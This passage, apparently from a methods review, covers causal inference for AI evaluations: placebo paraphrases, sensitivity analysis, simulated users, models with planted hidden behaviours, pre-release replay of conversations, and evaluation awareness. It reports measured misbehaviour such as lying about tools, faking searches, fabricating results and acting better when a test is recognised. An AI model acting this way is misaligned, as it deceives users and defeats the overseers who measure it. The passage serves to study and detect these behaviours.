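They used these matched paraphrases to recheck MedPerturb, which had reported that changing the gender or style of 100 patient descriptions influenced models more than it influenced human experts. They ran 120 tests, covering every combination of four kinds of edit, three treatment decisions, two models and five measures of change. Only five tests were significant, all for the smaller model and for edits that added expressive language such as exclamations. At their significance threshold, chance alone would produce an average of about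 0.5 false positives in 120 tests, so this effect is probably real. None of the gender edits had an effect detectably different from that of paraphrasing.

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly is not an adequate substitute for using a paraphrase as a placebo. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 it did not change them detectably more than a paraphrase did.

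Yang and colleagues also checked that their test could find an effect. They asked "Is this patient male?" before and after swapping the patient's gender, and the two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect on their answers to the same question, as it should.

The share of changed answers can hide a bias because it ignores the direction of the changes. In an invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a paraphrase changes 70 answers from yes to no and 70 from no to yes. A gender swap changes 130 from yes to no and 10 from no to yes. Both edits change 14% of the answers, but the swap lowers the rate of "yes" by 12 percentage points, while the paraphrase leaves it unchanged.

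This is why the researchers also used a regression that accounts for direction. They gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but the model was usually so sure of its answer that the shift rarely changed it. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, so counting changed answers would have shown almost no effect.

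An edit may have an effect even if it fails to beat the placebo. Paraphrases sometimes alter the meaning slightly, which makes the placebo too strong, and Yang and colleagues' medical datasets were small. For a line added to a prompt, such as "act independently", an irrelevant sentence of similar length would be a closer comparison than a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues also tried adding an irrelevant sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment."

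### Trends before the change

If an intervention begins at a known time, the analyst can run the same analysis on the period before it, when the effect should be zero. Economists and political scientists call this kind of check a placebo test too. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* cites a definition of a placebo test as a search for an association that should be absent if the design's assumptions hold.

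The difference-in-differences estimate of memorisation depends on such an assumption. In the earlier example, the log-probability of the training texts rose by 60 and that of the held-out texts by 30, which gave an estimated effect of 30. Suppose that in the previous interval, before the model was trained on the training texts, their log-probability rose by 40 and that of the held-out texts by 25. The training texts were already rising by 15 more than the held-out texts, so about half of the estimated effect may come from that existing difference in trends.

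If both had risen by 25, the estimate would have passed, but perhaps only because the test was too weak to detect a drift. If the earlier difference has a standard error of 10, a test at the 5% level will miss a real drift of 10 per interval about 83% of the time, even though that drift would account for a third of the estimated effect.

Parallel trends before a change also do not guarantee that the trends would have stayed parallel without it. If the training data contain near-copies of the held-out texts, and the model reaches them only after it trains on the group, the earlier trends will not reveal the problem. The company would face the same problem if some teams adopted "act independently" in March and also took on a harder project that month. Their rates of unsanctioned actions might have moved in parallel with other teams' rates until February, but the estimated effect of the instruction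 would include the effect of the project.

### Adding a known effect to real data

When an analysis finds no effect, the analyst can test whether it could have detected one by adding an effect of known size to the real data and running the analysis again.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) contains a null result of this kind. It asked whether language models had trained on the problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, after they became public on 6 February 2025. The paper compared each model's AIME score with its score on MATH-500, an older set of problems that every model in the study could have seen:

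log-odds of AIME score = α + β × (log-odds of MATH-500 score) + γN + ε

N is 1 for models released after the competition and 0 for earlier ones, so γ measures how much better the later models did on AIME than their MATH-500 scores would predict. With 90 models, γ was positive but not significant (p = 0.15), and the paper says modest contamination remains possible.

On the paper's released data, γ is about 0.58 with a standard error of 0.33. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds of every later model's AIME score raises the estimate to 1.38 and lowers the p-value to 0.0005. This shows only that the test can detect a shift of 1.38, because adding a constant to every case with N = 1 must raise γ by exactly that constant, and γ was already 0.58. To check whether the test can detect a shift of 0.8, the analyst should first subtract 0.58 from the same log-odds and then add 0.8.

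The test also doesn't show why γ is positive. Models that reason at length before answering became common around the same time, and if they improved more on AIME than on MATH-500, γ would rise without any contamination.

An added effect is even less informative about confounding. Suppose the company's analyst takes 50 harmless transcripts that include the instruction and relabels them as unsanctioned. The raw gap rises from 21 points to 26, so the analysis recovers the added 5 points exactly, but its estimate is still 16 points too high.

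Bots and colleagues describe a better version for this purpose, which adds the effect to a negative control. The true effect there is zero, so the total should equal the added effect. If the analyst doubles the rate of attachments among tasks with the instruction, from 37% to 74%, a sound analysis would give a ratio of 2. The raw comparison, 74% against 13%, gives 5.7.

If the analyst adds the effect by changing the final labels, the test leaves out the judge's errors, which can shrink a real effect. To include them, the analyst would have to write unsanctioned actions into the transcripts and have the judge label them.

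### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. By the omitted-variable formula, a feature that is 80 percentage points more common among tasks with the instruction would have to raise the rate of unsanctioned actions by about 26 points (21/0.8) to explain the whole 21-point gap. A feature only 40 points more common would have to raise it by about 53 points. A feature less than 21 points more common could not explain the whole gap, because no feature can raise a rate by more than 100 points.

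The analyst then has to judge whether such a feature is plausible. Someone who knows the company's work might well believe that difficulty comes close to being one.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, proposed a single number for regression results, the *robustness value*. It describes a confounder by two shares. One is how much of the variation in the intervention it explains, and the other is how much of the variation in the outcome it explains, in both cases after the regression has accounted for everything else. The robustness value is the share at which a confounder equally strong on both sides would reduce the estimate to zero. If R² is the share of the outcome's remaining variation that the intervention explains, and f² = R²/(1 − R²), then

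robustness value = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²].

One standard example uses survey data from Darfur to estimate how being directly harmed in the violence affected people's support for peace. The software tutorial *sensitivity analysis* gives an estimate of 0.097 and a robustness value of 13.9%, which means that a confounder explaining 13.9% of the residual variance in both direct harm and support for peace would be enough to reduce the estimate to zero. A confounder explaining 7.6% of both would be enough to make the estimate statistically insignificant.

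For the company's raw gap, R² is 7.6% and the robustness value is about 25%. Hardly any feature of a task explains a quarter of the variation in whether an agent breaks a rule, but a confounder can produce most of the gap while explaining much less. Difficulty explains only 2.7% of that variation after accounting for the instruction, yet it produces 16 of the 21 points because it explains 64% of the variation in who gets the instruction. A confounder linked this strongly to the instruction would need to explain only 4.7% of the outcome to remove the gap entirely. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes this trade-off, in which a confounder's share of either the instruction or the outcome can be below the robustness value if its share of the other is above it. The analyst therefore has to consider the two shares separately.

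That paper also extends the method to interventions applied to whole groups. This suits comparisons of published models, because one developer's models often share a training choice. A confounder can then bias the comparison only if its average differs between developers, however much it varies among one developer's models.

Analysts often argue that a hidden confounder is unlikely to be more than two or three times as strong as the strongest feature they recorded. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) says that bias from recorded features need not indicate the size of bias from unrecorded ones. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) notes that earlier methods of making this comparison can give wrong answers when the recorded features are correlated with the hidden one. In the company's log, the requesting department might be the strongest recorded feature, but if some departments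 mostly send hard tasks, its apparent strength partly reflects the unrecorded difficulty of those tasks.

### Combining logs with a small experiment and replay

A company that can run even a small experiment does not have to rely on plausibility. Jin and Syrgkanis consider a service whose users choose among several models. They combine a large log of those choices, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and replay of the models on stored inputs.

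The causal graph has five variables. X is the recorded context, such as an article to summarise, and U is everything unrecorded about the user. A is the chosen model, M is its output, and Y is the user's rating. U influences both the choice of model and the rating, so the log is confounded. The graph has no arrow from U to M, because the model has access only to its input. It also has no direct arrow from A to Y, which assumes that users rate the text and not the name of the model that wrote it.

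An invented example shows how the method works. Half of a service's readers are in a hurry and half are thorough, and they approve of summaries at these rates:

| Invented approval rates | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Readers in a hurry | 90% | 70% |
| Thorough readers | 30% | 90% |
| Average of both | 60% | 80% |

A terse model writes a short summary 90% of the time, and a wordy model does so 20% of the time. Across all readers, 60% approve of a short summary and 80% approve of a long one. If everyone used the terse model, 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 80% = 62% of readers would approve, compared with 76% for the wordy model. But 90% of readers in a hurry choose the terse model and 90% of thorough readers choose the wordy one, so the terse model looks better in the log, with 83% approval against 78%.

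In the experiment, chance decides who gets which model, so short and long summaries go to the same mixture of readers. The average ratings there are 60% for short summaries and 80% for long ones. Replay shows how often each model writes a short summary. Together they give the right answers. In general,

value of model a in context x = average of r(x, M) over replayed outputs M,

where r(x, m) is the average rating that output m receives in the experiment. The log cannot supply r. In the log, 75% of short summaries meet with approval instead of 60%, because readers in a hurry sought out the model that writes them. Comparing only outputs of the same length does not remove this bias.

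The log is still useful because real outputs differ in far more than length, and an experiment with 20 or 100 ratings gives a noisy estimate of r. Thousands of logged ratings can help show which features of a text matter, and the experiment can then correct the bias in the logged ratings.

For models that took part in the experiment, average ratings under random assignment estimate their values without bias, even without replay. Jin and Syrgkanis's claim that identifying each model's value requires both the experiment and replay is therefore too strong for these models. Replay extracts more information from a small experiment, because a rating of one model's short summary is informative about every model that writes similar summaries, perhaps including models that were not in the experiment.

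This benefit depends on assumptions that can fail. Replay must reproduce what the deployed model would have written, which it won't do if the stored inputs are incomplete or the developer has since updated the model. The experiment must include outputs like the replayed ones. Users must rate the same text in the same way whichever model wrote it, so a visible brand name could spoil the result. The user's hidden state may affect the output only through the recorded input, which rules out an assistant with unrecorded memories of earlier conversations. The experiment must also cover the same mixture of tasks as the population of interest, which it might not do if volunteers bring easier ones.

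Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the three sources. They measured *regret*, the average difference in score between the best model for a task and the model a method recommends, on a scale from 0 to 1. They first used simulated ratings with a known answer in 24 settings, which varied the strength of confounding, the size of the log (2,000 or 20,000 cases) and the size of the experiment (20 or 100 ratings). With the larger log and 20 experimental ratings, a method that pooled the log and the experiment was best at every strength of confounding. With the larger log and 100 ratings, the experiment alone was best in five of the six settings.

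With 100 experimental ratings and strong confounding, the log alone did better than the experiment alone when the log had 2,000 cases, but worse when it had 20,000. The longer log apparently led to worse recommendations, but the differences are only about 0.002. In all 24 settings, the best method led the runner-up by about that much or less.

They then used real outputs, with 20 systems summarising 48 news articles and a language model scoring the summaries. With 2,000 logged cases, regret was:

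| Method | 20 experimental ratings | 200 experimental ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment alone | 0.0170 | 0.0121 |
| Log alone | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Log and experiment pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |

The log seems to help when the experiment is tiny and to be unnecessary when it is larger, but its 0.0042 advantage is not much larger than the noise. The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet it scored 0.0140 instead of 0.0170 in the runs with 20 ratings and a longer log, a difference of 0.0030 from noise alone. The log-only method also did well throughout, which suggests that confounding caused little error in this benchmark.

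The experiment's value is clearer when estimating each model's average score. Estimates from the log alone had a typical error of 0.048. Jin and Syrgkanis corrected them by adding the average error of the log-based predictions on the randomised cases. With 100 experimental ratings this barely helped (0.046), but with 800 it reduced the typical error to 0.031. Another method used the log only to decide which features of the text to consider, and took all its ratings from the experiment. It had an error of 0.019 with 800 ratings, although it was the worst of the six at recommending a model for a particular article.

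In a third test, on software patches, the best method depended on how the score was weighted. When the score mostly reflected qualities such as a patch's size, the method that took only features from the log did well. Methods that used the logged ratings did better once the weight on whether the patch fixed the problem rose above about a quarter.

In all of these tests, the logs and experiments were artificial. For the two tests with real outputs, Jin and Syrgkanis drew the log and the experiment from the same store of outputs, using rules they had written for how users choose models. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real service's usage log alongside a randomised trial in the same service. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision with a live trial.

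## Do simulated stand-ins predict what deployed systems do?

A live trial exposes real users to a system that may behave badly, and an unreleased model has no users to recruit. Researchers therefore often study a *stand-in*, such as a language model playing a user, a model trained to misbehave in a known way, or a new model answering old conversations. They can usually assign interventions to stand-ins randomly and cheaply. But random assignment only ensures that the experiment measures the effect on the stand-in, which may differ from the effect on the deployed system or its users.

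### Simulated users that change with the intervention

To compare two versions of an assistant, a developer can give a language model a *persona*, such as "a 30-year-old man", have it talk to each version and ask it how satisfied it is. This can reveal obvious faults quickly. The digital bank Nubank runs batches of 100 simulated customer-service conversations in under ten minutes and has caught failed tool calls this way. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes Nubank's system, presents it as a development aid and leaves deployment decisions to live tests with customers.

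Estimating how much more satisfied real users would be is harder, because the simulated user may not stay the same person when the system changes. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of two health coaches, one that discusses exercise in technical terms and one that uses general terms. The persona doesn't specify how fit the user is, so the language model infers it from the conversation. It may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and someone less active with the other. The researchers call this *user drift*.

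Let L be the attributes in the persona, X all of the user's attributes, A the intervention and Y the user's answer. In an experiment with real people, the average answer under intervention a is

E[Y(a) | L] = Σ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | L), summed over all values of X.

In the simulation, P(X | A = a, L) replaces P(X | L), so each intervention meets its own population of users. An invented example shows the damage:

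| Invented satisfaction rates | Technical coach | General coach |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 80% | 60% |
| Less active users | 40% | 60% |

If half of all 30-year-old men are athletes, each coach satisfies 60% of the men and the true effect is zero. But if the language model plays an athlete in 80% of conversations with the technical coach and in 20% of conversations with the general one, the technical coach scores 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% and the general coach still scores 60%. Drift alone produces this 12-point gap. Assigning the coaches at random doesn't prevent it, because the simulated user changes after the assignment.

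Lin and colleagues detect drift with negative controls. After the conversation, they ask the simulated user about its race, citizenship or political party, which a chat about books could not change in a real person. Each question goes to a separate copy of the conversation, so the answers can't influence one another. The measure of drift is the *total variation distance* between the answers Z under the two interventions:

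TVD = ½ × Σ |P(Z | A = 1, L) − P(Z | A = 0, L)|

If 60% of simulated users claim to be Democrats after one intervention and 40% after the other, and the rest claim to be Republicans, the distance is 0.2. Even without drift, the distance would usually be above zero by chance. With 30 answers per intervention to an evenly split two-option question, it would average about 0.1.

Lin and colleagues tested six models, mostly with 100 personas and 30 trials each. In one setting, the simulated user read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then answered a survey question about illegal immigration. In two others, it discussed a book or film with an agent told to be positive or negative about it. Most models showed substantial drift. On films, the researchers found very little drift in the two models they expected to be weakest at inferring missing context, and they suggest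 that better inference causes more drift. The survey results don't fit this explanation well, because one of those two models, the small Gemma-3-4B, drifted most there.

They address this by specifying more of the persona in advance. They ask the simulated user for further attributes under both interventions, pick one of the answers at random, add it to the persona for both interventions and repeat the process. General demographic details such as income and education at first increased drift in several models. Details about religion, and then about the subject of the experiment, usually reduced it. The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, though for GPT-OSS-20B the drift in conversations with agents hardly fell.

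A settled estimate can still be wrong, and Lin and colleagues did not compare theirs with effects on real people. Some of their negative controls are also doubtful. The survey's controls included opinions on other policy issues, such as gun violence, but a statement about border security might change a real person's answers to those too. Part of the measured distance could then be a realistic response rather than drift.

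### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

Researchers usually validate simulated people by checking whether their answers resemble real people's answers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether this resemblance implies accurate estimates of treatment effects. It used an experiment that had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 messages and exercises about climate change or to a control group. Three small language models were given each participant's profile and any message the participant had seen. The models predicted belief in climate change, support for climate policies and how much work the participant would do to have trees planted, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

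The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, only 7% more than those of two ordinary regressions fitted to human answers. But their predictions of the experiment's effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4 points.

The two kinds of error can differ because a simulator's errors, like a judge's false alarms, cancel out of an effect only if they are the same in both groups. A simulator that predicts every answer 20 points too high still gets the effect right. If a simulator is perfect for the control group but 5 points too high for everyone who saw a message, its average individual error is only 2.5 points when the groups are equal in size, but its estimate of the effect is off by 5 points.

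Choosing the prompt that best predicted individual answers usually made the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared prompts using only 5,093 people from the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. The best prompt showed the model six real answers from similar people, but in the full data it increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of tree planting, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, which asked the model to reason from a person's values to their behaviour, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but it did not consistently score better at predicting individual answers.

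Across countries, the correlation between the two errors was only 0.10. It is probably weak partly because the human results are noisy. Each of the 12 groups had about 80 people in each of the 62 countries. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, even a perfect prediction of the true effects would appear to be off by 3 or 4 points. This noise cannot explain an error of 44 points. Two further experiments, with a total of 20,785 participants, also showed no consistent link between realism and accuracy.

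Li and Ji suggest that the models infer behaviour too directly from attitudes. Belief in climate change correlated with tree planting at 0.11 among real participants and at 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. The prompt about values raised the correlation to 0.75, but that prompt also gave the smallest overall errors in the effects, so the exaggerated link can't fully explain the errors. The study covers only climate topics and inexpensive models, and larger models may do better.

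Other comparisons are more favourable. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that compared simulated effects with human ones. The correlation was about 0.85 across 70 survey experiments in one study and about 0.5 across 156 experiments in the other. Both found that language models exaggerate effect sizes. In the larger study, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the original main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A model with both rates would be useless for deciding whether an effect exists, because it would produce one about as often when people had shown none as when they had.

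Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions, taken from work in econometrics, under which simulated answers can simply replace human ones:

- *No training leakage*. If the model has trained on the experiments that researchers use to validate it, its accuracy there says little about its accuracy on new ones. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers may have to use open models or experiments that postdate the training.
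- *Preserved identification*. The model's errors must not change the quantity that the analysis estimates. In a comparison of two groups, the average error has to be the same in both.

Highly accurate labels can still bias an estimate. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues describe, labels that were 90% accurate produced a bias of about 30%, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher who could show that such errors were harmless would already know the human effect well enough not to need simulated stand-ins.

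They recommend *statistical calibration*, which collects both human and simulated answers for a smaller sample and uses the difference to correct a large simulated one:

calibrated average = average simulated answer (large sample) + average of (human − simulated answer) (shared sample)

Doing this in each group and subtracting gives the effect. Jin and Syrgkanis corrected their estimates from logged ratings in the same way. If the shared sample is drawn at random from the population of interest, the correction removes the simulator's bias on average. How much precision it adds depends on how well the simulator predicts individuals. If simulated and human answers vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, this simple estimator is about as precise as one from 2.5 times as many people without simulation. If the correlation is 0.5, the simulation adds no precision.

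### Models with planted behaviours

In safety research, the stand-in is often a *model organism*, a model that researchers have trained to have a certain behaviour. They wrote or chose the training data, so they know what a method for detecting hidden behaviour ought to find. They can also compare the model organism with the original model to check that the training caused the behaviour. Kaplan's models trained on harmful medical advice are an example.

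However, training a model on one narrow subject may make the resulting behaviour unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 such models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), built from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had trained on harmful advice, six played a game in which they had to hide a word, and one had come to favour cats after training only on lists of numbers.

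The researchers gave each model and its original the same 10,000 ordinary web texts and recorded the activations in a middle layer. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

δ_j = average over texts of (fine-tuned model's activation at j − original model's activation at j).

When the researchers used a technique that translates activations into words on these differences, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, even though the web texts had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. They also tried *steering*, which means adding a multiple of δ_j to the activations while the model generates text. When they asked the model fine-tuned to love cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

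They then asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had been trained to do. When the agent had the results of these analyses and could ask the models five questions, it identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without the analyses, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. These success rates are based on fewer than 33 distinct behaviours, because the 20 models with false facts cover only five facts.

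Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every fine-tuning text was about the same subject, so a model could improve its predictions by always representing that subject. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ_j with its value in the original model. This made three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two of those three better at predicting ordinary text.

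Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 texts about a false fact made a large difference, and with equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject. However, mixing sometimes made models learn the false fact less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Training on fewer texts involved a similar trade-off. Ordinary training as a chat assistant, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

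A tool that reads activations may therefore succeed on planted models by detecting a trace that a deployed model lacks. This could be one reason why the tools Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help explain the behaviour of ordinary models, though they had helped on specially fine-tuned ones. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour, but caution that other artefacts may remain. A failure on a planted model is easier to interpret, since a method that can't find a behaviour with strong traces is unlikely to find a similar one with weak traces.

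### Replaying conversations before release

For a developer about to release a new model, users' conversations with the previous model are a closer stand-in for deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. The pipeline takes a random sample of recent, de-identified ChatGPT conversations and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next answer, and a judge labels it. The share of answers that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is in use, OpenAI applies the same judge to real conversations and compares the observed rate with the forecast.

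The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about tools. Williams and colleagues made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcomes. They registered these forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They revised them on 20 April, after the release and after improving the pipeline, and first looked at the outcomes on 21 April.

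The best-known result covers 13 cases in which the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Only 4 of the 13 changes came with GPT-5.4, and replay was right on all four while the standard test was right on two. Three of the standard test's six failures were on extremist content, where it predicted no direction because every model had scored zero. It was right in 7 of the 10 cases where it did predict one. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of this size.

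The forecasts of actual rates were often close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts.

| Cases per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
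| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. In the last row, its forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming the same rate as for GPT-5.2 would have been closer. Replay was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was not better overall on the registered measure of accuracy (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly there, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

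To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the replay environment or chance. The environment caused the largest errors. Using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's had an effect of at most a factor of about 2.5. The researchers believe the main fault was a difference between the replay and production software, which they have since corrected.

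### What replay leaves out

Let h be a conversation up to the user's latest message. The rate of misbehaviour after release is

actual rate = Σ P_new(h) × P(misbehaviour | new model, h), summed over all conversations h,

while replay estimates

replayed rate = Σ P_old(h) × P(misbehaviour | new model, h).

Replay changes the model but keeps the old mixture of conversations, P_old, and users may behave differently once they have the new model. In an invented example, a new model fabricates results in 2% of long research tasks and never elsewhere. If such tasks make up 1% of the old conversations, replay predicts 20 cases per 100,000 answers, however many old conversations are replayed. If users bring the new model more of these tasks because it is much better at research, and the tasks' share rises to 4%, the actual rate will be 80 per 100,000.

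The old conversations also contain the old model's answers, so a replay cannot show how a user would respond to the new model's first answer, or whether the user would push it further over several turns. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not improve their forecasts much. Using the previous model's conversations caused only a small error, but all four models were similar products, and the researchers warn against assuming the error would stay small after a large change in what a model can do.

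Replay can also miss very rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Simulating agents also means simulating their tools, because a replayed agent must not delete real files or send real emails. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another language model invent the tools' responses. When that model had little information, a judge mistook the simulated sessions for real ones only 11.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The rate rose to 49.5% when the model could use the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. Li and Ji's results suggest that such realism doesn't prove that the forecasts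 are accurate. More relevantly, replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. The paper also forecasts rates for GPT-5.5 but doesn't report whether they proved correct.

Outside researchers have no access to private conversations, so the team also tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, the team correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time.

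### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently in a test because it can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 by having separate copies of the model read its transcripts and classify them as tests or real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. They also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, OpenAI reports, 5.1% of replayed ones.

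A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from two groups of tests for scheming and cheating, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about oversight more generally appeared in 62% to 76% of the test transcripts and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, replay was within a factor of 2.6 of real use. The searches would miss any awareness that the model didn't write down, and they don't measure how much awareness changed its behaviour.

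A model's ability to recognise tests can bias the measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 5% of all others. A test it always recognises will give a rate of 1%, while replayed conversations that it identifies as tests 5% of the time will give 4.8%, close to the true rate in use.

Evaluation awareness can also distort the estimated effect of training. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the test cases it recognises as tests and in 5% of the others. If it recognises 20% of test cases at first, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%. If further training only makes it better at spotting tests, so that it recognises 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.8%. The training would seem to have cut misbehaviour by more than half, although the model would behave as before with real users. A developer could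 check for this by measuring how often the model recognises tests before and after training, and by comparing both versions on replayed conversations.
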